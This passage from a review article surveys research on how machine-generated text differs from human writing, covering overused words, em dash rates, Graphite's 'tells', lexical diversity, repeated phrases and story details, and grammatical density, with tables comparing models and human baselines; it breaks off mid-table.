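| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 3 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 7 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | November 2022 | 25 |
| LLaMA 1 | February 2023 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4 |

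Only five of the 44 papers used a model family released in 2024 or later. HAP-E is one of the five, but its models date from the spring and summer of 2024. A gap of even a few months can matter, since Herbold reported opposite results for lexical diversity from two models that OpenAI released less than four months apart.

Nieth and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, from Llama 3.1 (July 2024) to Apertus, a Swiss open model (September 2025). They also tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, both from the spring of 2025.

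### What newer studies have added

Researchers have made the most progress on models and genres. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) measured 284 features in text from 30 models and 10 sources, including news, stories, reviews and scientific writing. They trained classifiers on these features and tested whether those trained on some models or kinds of text also worked on others. This addresses whether findings about one model hold for the rest, which the survey left open.

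The classifiers carried over only partly to new model families and kinds of text. The researchers scored each classifier by macro F1, which gives human and machine text equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect sorting. Classifiers trained and tested on the same model family averaged 0.74. When the researchers left a family out of the training data and tested on it, the average fell to 0.62. Leaving out a kind of text lowered the average from 0.90 to 0.80. Many features that earlier papers had proposed as signs of machine writing depended on context. Measures of vocabulary variety were the most reliable across contexts.

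OpenAI's models were the exception. Classifiers trained without OpenAI text scored 0.61 on it, compared with 0.56 for classifiers trained only on OpenAI text. El Attar and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models share markers with other LLMs. If so, findings from a literature built largely on GPT-3.5 might apply to other LLMs, but both scores are low, so these markers cannot be very distinctive.

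The study is also less current than the number of models makes it look, because 27 of the 30 come from an older benchmark and date from 2023 or earlier, such as OPT and FLAN-T5. The researchers added Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2, and used GPT-5.6-sol only in a separate test set. All the texts are in English, and every model in the main set had to continue a human text from its first 30 words.

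Nieth and colleagues used fewer models but paid more attention to genre. No single model came closest to human writing in all five genres (conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news), and larger models were not consistently closer than smaller ones. A ranking based on one genre may therefore be wrong for another. The study covered only open models and, to save computing time, tested the effect of rewording the prompt only in the conversation genre.

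Other work has begun to compare prompts. For each model and each way of generating text, *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) separately ranks the features that distinguish human from machine text. The models paraphrased human texts, rewrote them to be subtly or strongly more persuasive, or wrote more freely. None of the nine multi-prompt papers in the survey made a comparison like this, but the study covers only persuasive writing. Because it compares different tasks, it also doesn't show how much the style changes when a user words the same request differently. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied the genre requested and found that ChatGPT's style changed between Wikipedia entries and college essays but remained distinguishable from human writing in both.

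The largest gap in the research is still languages other than English. *Detecting ChatGPT* (2023), a review, called the characteristics of ChatGPT's text largely "language-agnostic" on the basis of languages such as English, French and Chinese, and listed a lack of errors as one of them. But a 2024 study in the survey found that GPT-4's clinical texts in Japanese often contained grammatical mistakes and even words in the wrong language.

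Researchers have now studied Hindi, Korean and Russian, but these studies are hard to compare with the English work. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) finds that models' Hindi texts contain more characters, words, sentences and punctuation marks than human ones. These totals all rise with length, so they mostly show that the models wrote more. Studying Korean requires features that English studies do not count. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) cites earlier work that identified machine-generated Korean partly by how rigidly it followed spacing and punctuation rules. For Russian, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines how the conditions under which a text was produced can confound detection. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) covers English and Arabic with six models, but it analyzes linguistic features by emotion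 only in the English texts.

In *Human or Machine?*, Ahmad, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues reviewed 30 benchmark corpora and still called for more diverse ones. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) covers the widest range of material, with 16 datasets, nine languages, nine subject areas and 11 models, but it examines what readers notice. One annotator, for instance, recognized machine-written summaries of peer reviews by their bullet points and by headings such as "Strengths" and "Weaknesses." To compare the rates of grammatical features across languages, researchers still have to set a Hindi result from one group of models and prompts beside an English result from another, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the language.

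## Which words and punctuation marks do language models overuse, and do the habits last?

Popular advice on spotting machine-generated text tends to name a few words, such as "delve" and "tapestry," and the em dash (—). In some measurements, models use certain words more than a hundred times as often as people do. But such ratios are easy to misread, and the advice goes out of date when developers release new models.

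### Large ratios and rare words

In the HAP-E corpus, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, as Reinhart, Markey and colleagues report in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024). They ranked each model's words by how far its rate exceeded the human one:

| Model | Two most overused words (multiple of the human rate) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | camaraderie (162), tapestry (155) |
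| GPT-4o Mini | camaraderie (171), tapestry (147) |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | unease (63), palpable (47) |
| Llama 3 70B, base | bananas (31), paperback (30) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | Deborah (52), Rambo (22) |

The tuned models from OpenAI and Meta overused some of the same words. GPT-4o also overused "palpable," and the larger tuned Llama also overused "camaraderie." The words that the base models overused seem to depend more on what the texts happened to be about. Most of the words GPT-4o overused would not stand out in a novel, but Reinhart and colleagues point out that the models used them across many genres, including some where readers would not expect them.

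The ratio of 155 for "tapestry" is imprecise because it is based on very few human uses. The word appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs, or about 1,900 of 8,290. Dividing 1,900 by 155 gives roughly a dozen uses in the matching human chunks, which contain about four million words. The human count would be somewhat higher if GPT-4o often repeated the word within a text. If people had happened to use it 20 times, the ratio would have been about 95. The 23% figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the human count.

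A ratio can mislead badly when most of a word's uses come from one output. "Deborah" topped the list for the base version of Llama 3 8B, with a ratio of 52, mostly because a single output repeated the name 308 times. That output was enough because the human texts contained only about six Deborahs (308 ÷ 52). The ratio for "tapestry" is about three times as high, but that word was used across some 1,900 outputs.

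Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, uses a method that guards against both problems. GPT-4.1 Mini received the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and continued them. Juzek looked at 12 tokens of each continuation and counted a word only once per continuation, so a repetitive output could add no more than one to the total. Words that the model used in fewer than 20 continuations did not enter the ranking. For the rest, Juzek calculated:

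prevalence = (continuations containing the word + ½) ÷ (all continuations + 1)

Adding ½ to both counts makes it possible to calculate a ratio even when people never used the word. In English, "additionally" appeared in 421 model continuations and no human ones, so its ratio is 421.5 ÷ 0.5 = 843. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 model continuations and 16 human ones, so its ratio is 314. "Additionally" ranks first, but the size of its lead depends on the choice of ½. Adding 1 instead would halve its ratio to 422 and hardly change the ratio for "emphasize." Ranking by absolute difference reverses the order, because the model used "emphasize" in 5.2% of its continuations and "additionally" in only 0.4%.

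The zero for "additionally" may also reflect where the continuations ended. Writers usually put the word at the beginning of a sentence, and each human continuation stopped at the end of its sentence, while the model could finish the sentence early and begin another.

### Everyday words and punctuation

Terčon and Dobrovoljc also collected findings about ordinary vocabulary and punctuation, which get less attention than rare words. Their survey covers mostly older models, especially GPT-3.5.

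| | More common in machine text | Less common in machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | others, researchers, knowledgeable | say, hate, read, look, hear |
| Conjunctions | and | but, because, although, if |
| Pronouns and possessives | their | I, my, it, they, us |
| Modal verbs | can | will, would, might, could |
| Prepositions | by, with, for | about, before, since |
| Punctuation | periods, single quotation marks | commas, question marks, dashes, parentheses, semicolons, colons |

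The content words partly reflect what the texts were about. "Waitstaff," another word more typical of machine text, presumably comes from restaurant reviews. The conjunctions are more interesting, since writers use "because," "although" and "if" to show how one claim bears on another, while "and" leaves the reader to work it out. The findings on function words come from only three papers, two of which share an author, and those on individual punctuation marks come from two.

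A newer comparison suggests that some of these habits have lasted. In July 2026 The Economist asked ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to write versions of its own articles from AI-generated summaries, without consulting the web. The human and machine texts totaled 1.2 million words. The Economist found that "delve" had disappeared, while nominalizations and long words remained. According to excerpts that the technology writer John Gruber published that August, the chatbots overused "and" more than any other word, used fewer commas and semicolons than people did, and used hardly any parentheses. These four findings match the survey's, even though the models are several generations newer.

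*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of "delve" also rose and fell in published research. In papers from a major computing conference, it peaked in 2024 and was back at its old rate by 2026, although "underscore" kept rising.

The Economist attributes part of the punctuation gap to the chatbots' longer sentences and part to their failure to quote experts. A chatbot working from a summary has no interviews to quote, so some of the gap probably comes from the task. Because The Economist's house style could also have distorted the results, its journalists compared the machine texts with articles from CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post, and with passages from hit novels.

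### The em dash comes and goes

The early studies in the survey found fewer dashes in machine text than in human text, but the em dash later became the best-known sign of AI writing. In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI after a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner included an em dash (Drucker, *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, 2026).

The early studies and the later reputation could both be right, because the rate differs greatly between models. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. The table shows some of the results.

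| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.2 on average (range 0.33 to 17.12) |

Testing only GPT-4.1 would suggest that OpenAI's models use far too many em dashes, while testing only GPT-5.4 would suggest the opposite. The human average is also an unreliable standard because it comes from eight essays whose em dash rates differ by a factor of about 50. At least one of those essays had a higher rate than any model in the study.

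By July 2026, only Claude used more em dashes than people in The Economist's comparison, and ChatGPT used the fewest of any writer, human or machine. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that September. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) cites figures from Graphite, a digital marketing agency, of 2.92 em dashes per thousand words for Claude Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one every 67,000 words. Arena.ai separately found a 95% drop, according to InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026).

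Opus 5.5 now uses far fewer em dashes than people do, so a low rate rather than a high one distinguishes its writing from theirs. But the number of em dashes is weak evidence about who wrote any one text. If dashes occur at random, a person who uses 0.33 per thousand words will write about 72% of their thousand-word texts without any.

Counting only em dashes can be misleading. Kosch and colleagues found none in the conference's papers from 1982 to 1990 because of how the volumes were scanned, so they counted em dashes, en dashes, double hyphens and spaced hyphens together. If a model switched to spaced hyphens, a count of em dashes alone could also make the habit seem to have ended. Freeburg counted only em dashes, but checked that the Llama models were not using substitutes.

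### How Graphite defines a marker

Graphite, a search marketing agency, has published the broadest comparison of recent model versions. Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, advises readers to take the study "with a grain of salt" because of Graphite's business. Graphite sells advice about web content, so it benefits from publicity about AI writing. But it lets anyone download its articles and word counts, so other researchers can check the results.

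*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) describes the study, which compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 machine articles on the same topics (10,000 from each of nine models). The human articles predate ChatGPT. According to InternetUA, Graphite had models summarize the human articles and write new versions of them. Every model received the same prompt, which did not ask it to imitate a person or avoid known markers, so the study measures the models' default habits.

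Graphite calls its markers "tells." A tell can be a single word, a phrase of two or three words, or a "frame," which is a pattern with gaps of up to three words, such as "why _ matters." It must occur at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones and meet a minimum frequency. Druck and colleagues found nearly 13,000 tells.

That number overstates how many distinct habits there are, because many of the tells overlap. Graphite's October update, also titled *AI Tells* (2026), lists "this matters," "why _ matters" and "matters most" separately for Opus 5.5, though all three belong to one habit of telling readers what is important. The definition also gives every tell equal weight, so "this matters," which occurs at 116 times the human rate, adds no more to the total than "in practice," which occurs at 7 times.

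A threshold of twice the human rate also exaggerates turnover. A phrase that falls from 2.1 times the human rate in one version to 1.9 times in the next drops off the list, although no reader would notice the change. Nearly any individual writer would also have tells by this definition. A columnist, for example, would easily use a favorite phrase at twice the average rate of thousands of other people. A total of 3,000 or 4,000 tells would be easier to interpret if we knew how many a single prolific human author has in the same amount of text.

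The age of the human articles keeps machine text out of the human sample, but it may also make expressions that became popular among people after 2022 look like machine habits.

### How much changes between versions

According to Druck, 65% of the tells were unique to one model family. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra favored corrections such as "rather than" and "not simply," Claude Opus 5 favored superlatives such as "single most," and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored formal transitions such as "furthermore." Opus 5 used the frame "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people did.

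Habits also changed within model families. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as its successor, Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which used "can help you" 8 times as often as Opus 5. More oddly, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 overused the word "goblins."

Druck reports that Sol and Astra shared 45% of all the different tells found in either model. This measure makes the turnover look larger than it was. Astra had about 3,700 tells and Sol slightly fewer. If both had exactly 3,700, a 45% overlap would mean that they shared about 2,300 of about 5,100 different tells. About 62% of Sol's tells would then also appear in Astra, even with a threshold that removes borderline cases.

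Juzek also found continuity among earlier OpenAI models. The rankings of overused words for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 Mini, released about two years apart, had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation with GPT-4.1 Mini was 0.85 for a version of Claude Haiku but only 0.46 for a version of Gemini, so models from different companies differed more than the two OpenAI models did. Each correlation covers more than a thousand words, so it can stay high even if a few well-known words disappear.

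In Korean, which words a model overuses seems to depend more on the model's age than on its maker. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, had five models draft research abstracts from titles. The verb *giyeohada* ("contribute") appeared in 77% of drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 72% of drafts by the Korean model EXAONE 3.5, both from 2024. Among the 2026 models, it appeared in only 5–6% of drafts by two OpenAI models and 20% of drafts by Claude Sonnet 5. The Korean verbs for "emphasize" and "explore" followed much the same pattern.

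Lee and Graphite counted different things, which may explain why Lee's result seems to conflict with Graphite's finding that most tells belong to a single model family. Lee tested a few dozen common words and expressions on 60 to 100 drafts per model. Graphite's list includes thousands of phrases, and two companies' models are less likely to share an exact three-word phrase than a common verb. Models of the same generation may therefore overuse similar words but different stock phrases. Nobody has tested this with the same models and the same kinds of expression in both languages.

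### Are newer models more human?

Druck reports that the average strength of 11 well-known markers of machine-generated text fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. Astra now uses well-known markers such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than the human writers did. But its overall word use has moved away from the human pattern and is now further from it than GPT-4.1's, so these markers are a poor guide to the rest of its vocabulary.

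This is possible because the famous markers make up very little of a text. Even when "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's 500-word outputs, it accounted for only about one word in 2,000. An editor would welcome its removal, but the overall distribution of words would barely change. If a new version instead raised the share of "and" from 2.5% to 3% of all words, the change would involve one word in 200, ten times as many, but few readers would complain.

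Claude's word choice has moved closer to that of human writers. Graphite measures this with a divergence score, which compares how often human and machine articles use each word. A lower score means more similar usage.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
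| Mannered prose (human articles: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the divergence fell by 19% but the number of tells fell by only 4%. The count has fallen more since Opus 4, which had 3,746 tells. Which company's model writes more like a human also depends on the measure. Opus 5.5 has about half of Astra's divergence, but Astra is closer to the human score for mannered prose (metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement). That score is less trustworthy than the word counts because Claude Opus 5 assigned it, and some of the writing it judged was its own.

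The loss of famous markers is therefore poor evidence that a model's writing has become more human. Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for particular tells and try to remove them. If so, the best-known markers are the least reliable guide to the rest of a model's writing. Comparing the whole vocabulary gives better evidence, and it shows Claude becoming more similar to human writing and GPT becoming less similar.

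Even the divergence score measures only the average use of single words in one kind of web article. Franzen notes that it doesn't show whether readers would think a person wrote a particular article. A model could also match the human average even if its articles were far more alike than people's are.

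## Is machine-generated text less varied than human writing?

A text can use many different words and still closely resemble the next text from the same source. Here are two invented story openings from a model and two from different people:

| Source | Opening | Different words (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Elias kept the old lighthouse. One stormy night, a lost sailor knocked. | 12 |
| Model | Elias kept the old lighthouse. One stormy morning, a lost child knocked. | 12 |
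| First person | Dad sold the boat, the trailer and the oars, and then cried. | 9 |
| Second person | My boss lost my file, so my week got worse and worse. | 9 |

Neither of the model's two openings repeats a word, so each has a type-token ratio of 1.0, compared with 0.75 for each human opening. But the model's openings share ten of their twelve words, while the human openings share only "and." If we join each pair into a single 24-word text, the human pair has the higher ratio, with 17 different words (0.71) to the model's 14 (0.58). A study that scores each text separately can therefore get a different result from one that pools many texts, even for the same writing.

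### Variety of words within a text

Most of the papers in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey that measured lexical diversity found less of it in machine-generated text, but that evidence comes largely from GPT-3.5. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) compared a student's essay on each of 90 topics with one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. On MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, the students averaged 95.7, GPT-3.5 75.7 and GPT-4 108.9. Both models received the same prompt and wrote essays of about 250 words, so the 33-point gap between them must come from the models.

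A change of model can't explain every conflict, however, because GPT-3.5 itself has come out on both sides. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one essay question to 240 people and to four ChatGPT models, which wrote 30 essays each. The question was whether broad knowledge is better than specialization. They measured MATTR with a window of 50 words and counted all forms of a word as one:

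| Writer | Average length (words) | Different words per 50 |
|---|---|---|
| People (averages of eight groups) | 266–287 | 38.3–38.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 45.0 |

In this comparison, GPT-3.5's vocabulary was more varied than people's and about as varied as GPT-4's. People also repeated words within a short span about twice as often as GPT-3.5 and more than three times as often as o4-mini.

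One possible explanation is that the human writers differed between studies. *Identifying ChatGPT-generated texts in EFL students' writing* (Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 essays with those of 140 first-year university students in Japan who were learning English, and found more lexical diversity in the ChatGPT essays. Herbold's students weren't native speakers either, but they had posted their essays on a forum to get feedback from native speakers and had probably revised them. Kendro's participants received a flat fee and may have hurried.

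General writing skill is a less convincing explanation. Kendro and colleagues grouped their participants by education, from high school to doctorate, and by whether English was their first language. The groups did not differ significantly on the six measures of diversity, and a classifier using four of those measures predicted a writer's education or first language no better than chance. Effort and revision could still matter, and none of these three studies included professional essayists.

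Text length explains some other conflicts, especially in studies that use the raw type-token ratio. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), Gemini's texts in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages, had ratios of 0.81 to 0.96, compared with 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o Mini's, but Gemini's texts were much shorter. Across all its Hausa texts, GPT-4o Mini used 13,895 different words to Gemini's 3,977. Neither comparison settles which model has the more varied vocabulary, because longer texts lower the ratio and raise the number of different words. The Hindi results in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* have the same problem, since most models used more different words than people did but had lower ratios. MTLD and MATTR largely correct for length, so length is unlikely to explain why Herbold and Kendro disagree about GPT-3.5.

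Several early findings of low diversity came from pooled texts. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) compared one human answer with one ChatGPT answer for each of a large set of questions. ChatGPT's answers were longer but used fewer distinct words in total. Length can't explain this, since longer texts normally contain more distinct words. But the human answers came from many people, each with their own vocabulary, while the ChatGPT answers came from one model. *ChatGPT as a commenter to the news* (2023) joined all the comments on an article before measuring them. On one article, human comments scored 14.4 on a type-token ratio adjusted for length, and six sets of GPT-3.5 comments scored 8.7 to 9.8. As in the lighthouse example, such a gap could arise even if each machine comment were as varied as a human one.

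A model's settings can also change the result. *Beware of Words* (2024) found that ChatGPT's lexical diversity rose with its presence penalty, a setting that makes words less likely once the model has used them. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) analyzed 467,985 English texts by people and by 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in eight kinds of writing. The average type-token ratio was 0.64 for people and 0.60 or 0.65 for GPT-4, depending on how the system chose its tokens. For the base model MPT-30B, always taking the most probable token gave a ratio of 0.20. Adding a similar setting, a repetition penalty, raised the ratio to 1.00, which means that texts averaging 192 words hardly repeated any word, even "the." People don't write English this way, so a higher ratio is not always better.

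The broadest recent evidence goes against the old consensus. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 models 112 writing tasks and collected 19,928 emails, social media posts, essays and workplace messages. They considered treating low lexical diversity as a sign of poor AI prose, but dropped the idea because every model had a higher MTLD than the human texts in all four categories. However, the human texts were old Enron emails, blog posts, tweets and Discord chat messages, not responses to the same tasks. The tweets and chat messages averaged only about 14 words, far too few for a reliable MTLD score on each one. The size of the gap therefore means little, but its direction agrees with Kendro's results. Recent chatbots seem to use at least as varied a vocabulary within a text as people do in everyday writing.

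### Repeated phrases and sentence patterns

Text can repeat grammatical patterns even when its words vary. A recurring sequence of parts of speech is called a template. For example, the film-review phrases "a moving portrait of a divided family" and "a thrilling account of a daring robbery" share only the words "a" and "of," but both consist of a determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective and noun. According to Terčon and Dobrovoljc, Shaib and colleagues (2024) found that LLMs repeated longer templates more often than human authors did. The rates varied by task and model, and the study predates the current generation of chatbots.

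In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared the grammatical constructions in opening paragraphs from The New York Times with those in paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. They identified the constructions with the English Resource Grammar and scored each collection on an index that rises when writers use more constructions and use them more evenly. Human journalists used a more diverse set of constructions than any of the models. Instruction-tuned models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, scored lower than base models from 2023. Scores for the human articles hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

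Gude and colleagues also measured the diversity of "lexical types," which are grammatical classes of words, such as verbs that take two objects. The base models scored higher than the journalists, while the newer models scored much lower than the base models. This is compatible with Kendro's finding that newer models have a more varied vocabulary, because a model could use many different verbs and still choose most of them from a few classes. Gude and colleagues suggest that newer models avoid names, dates and measurements, which reduces the variety of both constructions and lexical types. They can't attribute the whole decline to instruction tuning, because the newer models also received different prompts and mostly came from different families.

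Researchers can also study repetition by checking whether a model's phrases already appear in its training data, as McCoy and colleagues (2023) did for models of GPT-2's generation. According to Terčon and Dobrovoljc, sequences of more than six words were new more often in machine text than in human text, while shorter ones were new less often. The models therefore tended to combine familiar short phrases into new longer passages. This result is now mainly of historical interest. Novelty also differs from variety, since a model could invent a phrase and then use it in every text.

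*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) counted repeated phrases in two collections of about eight million words, one written by people and one by various models. The table gives distinct n-grams as a share of all n-grams.

| | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1.5% (122,758 different words) | 0.6% (46,260) |
| 2-grams | 25.5% | 16.5% |
| 3-grams | 65.6% | 47.3% |
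| 4-grams | 88.7% | 68.8% |

The models used "one of the most" 2,787 times and the people used it 870 times. To measure how much common phrases dominate each collection, Massaro ranked the n-grams by frequency and plotted the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of rank. A steeper line means the top phrases account for more of the text. For 4-grams, the slope was −0.18 in the human collection and −0.38 in the machine one. These slopes imply that the hundredth most common 4-gram is 34% rarer than the tenth in human text and 58% rarer in machine text. The machine slope remained steeper when Massaro left out n-grams that occurred only once, so misspellings and other one-off forms probably don't explain the difference.

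The two collections were not matched text by text, so a difference in topics might explain the repetition in the machine-generated texts. If the models answered a narrower range of prompts than the people wrote about, their texts would share more words and phrases for that reason alone. The counts are also pooled, so we can't tell whether a phrase recurs within one text or appears in thousands of separate ones.

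Massaro also compared a 31,000-word "memoir" generated by ChatGPT in 2022 with an equally long part of *The Education of Henry Adams*. The phrase "as an AI" appears 110 times in the machine memoir, while the most frequent three-word phrase in the Adams text, "he could not," appears 22 times. The comparison shows repetition within a single long text, but one early chatbot book and one literary classic are weak evidence about machine or human writing in general.

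Massaro infers from the greater variety of phrases in human writing that a person will probably express more ideas than a model in the same number of words. The argument assumes that different word sequences make different claims and identical ones make the same claim. This assumption is too strong, because "The shop was closed" and "we found the store shut" report the same thing but share only the word "the". A writer who kept rephrasing one idea would therefore score well on phrase variety.

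### Differences between texts

Similarities between texts are often in their content, which vocabulary counts can miss. *Echoes in AI* (2025) analyzed 100 continuations by GPT-4 of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up." Some similarities were in single words, such as the frequent use of "bakery," but others were in the plot. The paper notes that lexical diversity cannot measure repetition in plot.

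*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found that four language models often reused the same details in their stories. The researchers gave each model five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story," and ran each version 1,000 times per model, producing 20,000 stories with a total of 12.8 million words. They then used a language model to extract the characters' names, settings and professions, and picked out the most common words of each kind. At least one of 11 such words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret."

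The models shared the lighthouse but had different favorite names. These are their rates per million words:

| Source | Elias | Mara | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 48 | 3 | 9,012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10,752 | 1 | 153 | 3,868 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 899 | 10,718 | 110 | 1,328 |
| OLMo 7B Thinking | 893 | 85 | 6,626 | 1,959 |
| 2,700 published books | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

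The 88.3% figure needs care because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in these stories, and any large collection of stories has some recurring names and jobs. But the same words were rare in 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum. At most 1.4% of those stories contained any of the words, based on adding up the number of stories that contained each one. The words were also uncommon in the stories used in OLMo 3's later training, where about 4% contained one, so the model was not simply reproducing the most frequent names and settings.

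The human stories are an imperfect baseline because members of the Reddit forum respond to a huge variety of prompts, while the models' prompts gave them almost no direction. A fairer test would give thousands of people the same three words, "Write a story." Many might choose dragons or a first day at school, but it is hard to believe that half would choose a lighthouse. Without such a test, we can't say how much of the gap comes from the bare prompt. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behavior with more complex prompts, but their measurements cover only the simple ones.

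The evidence is less clear for other genres. Zanotto and Aroyehun treated each text as a point whose coordinates were ten features, including text length, sentence length, type-token ratio and emotional vocabulary. They measured each text's distance from the average point for its source and used the standard deviation of those distances as a measure of variability. Human texts varied more than machine texts, and the newer models had similar variability to one another.

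This measure has two weaknesses. If texts were spread evenly around a circle, they would all be the same distance from the center, so their variability would be zero however different they were. Text length may also dominate the results. The variability of human poetry runs into the hundreds, which would be hard to reach without a feature like length that has values in the hundreds. Human texts did vary more in length. The standard errors that Zanotto and Aroyehun report imply a standard deviation of about 320 words for human texts and 94 for those from one version of GPT-4. Part of the greater variety measured in human writing may therefore come from mixing very short and very long texts.

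When Zanotto and Aroyehun used style embeddings instead, the difference largely disappeared. A style embedding is a list of numbers from a neural network trained to place texts of similar style close together, whatever their topic. By this measure, chat models varied about as much as people did, and more than models without chat training. The embeddings may capture differences that the ten features miss, but it's hard to tell which ones. The newest models in the study date from 2023, so it can't show whether current chatbots have become more alike.

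Kendro's essays avoid some of these problems because every person and every model answered the same question. In each group of people, the number of different words per 50 had a standard deviation between 1.6 and 2.1. Among the essays from any one model, it was between 0.6 and 0.8. Longer texts give steadier averages, but GPT-4.5's essays were only about 30% longer than the human ones, and their scores were still less than half as spread out. Each model used a more varied vocabulary than people did, but the degree of variety changed little from one essay to the next.

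## How does the grammar of machine-generated text differ?

Instruction-tuned models tend to write densely, turning verbs and adjectives into nouns and attaching extra clauses to their sentences. The most detailed measurements come from the HAP-E corpus, in which six models continued human texts of six kinds. Base models stay much closer to human grammar, and separating base from tuned models resolves several apparent contradictions between studies.

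### Four features of a dense style

Reinhart and colleagues found that all four tuned models in HAP-E overused the same four structures. The table lists GPT-4o's rates per thousand words, with invented examples that show each structure in italics.

| Feature | Example | Human rate | GPT-4o rate | Ratio | Paired *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The council expanded the bus network, *cutting waits by half*. | 1.7 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 1.38 |
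| Nominalization | The *development* of the network brought an *improvement* in *reliability*. | 14.6 | 31.2 | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| "That" clause as subject | The council extended the route *that serves the hospital*. | 2.1 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Phrasal coordination | The new buses are *clean and quiet*. | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 0.81 |

A participial clause adds a second event without its own subject or tense. It can also leave the connection between the events vague. For example, "The service expanded, cutting waits by half" only implies that the expansion caused the shorter waits. GPT-4o sometimes used two participial clauses in one sentence, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

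The feature called "'that' clause as subject" is a relative clause in which "that" is the subject, as in "The graphs that are presented above," which Colando and colleagues quote from a student report. The name is misleading because it suggests that the whole clause is the subject, as in "That the bus was late surprised nobody." Terčon and Dobrovoljc repeat the misleading description in their survey. Part of the increase is a change of pronoun, because GPT-4o used relative clauses with "who" or "which" as subject only 66% as often as people did. With all three pronouns combined, it used such clauses about 1.6 times as often as people did.

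Ratios and effect sizes rank the four features differently. Nominalizations increased by a smaller factor than "that" clauses, but their effect size is much larger. A 500-word human chunk contains about seven nominalizations and only one such "that" clause, so a doubling of nominalizations is more consistent across texts. If the differences followed a bell curve, GPT-4o would have used more nominalizations than the human writer in about 89% of pairs and more "that" clauses in about 78%.

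Reinhart and colleagues call the tuned models' style noun-heavy, which fits GPT-4o better than Llama. Excluding nominalizations, GPT-4o used 3% more nouns than people did, while the larger tuned Llama used 5% fewer. Llama used more nominalizations than people did, but still slightly fewer nouns overall.

### Where GPT-4o and Llama 3 differ

On many other features, the two companies' models departed from human writing in opposite directions. Here are some of their rates as a percentage of the human rate:

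| Feature | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, tuned |
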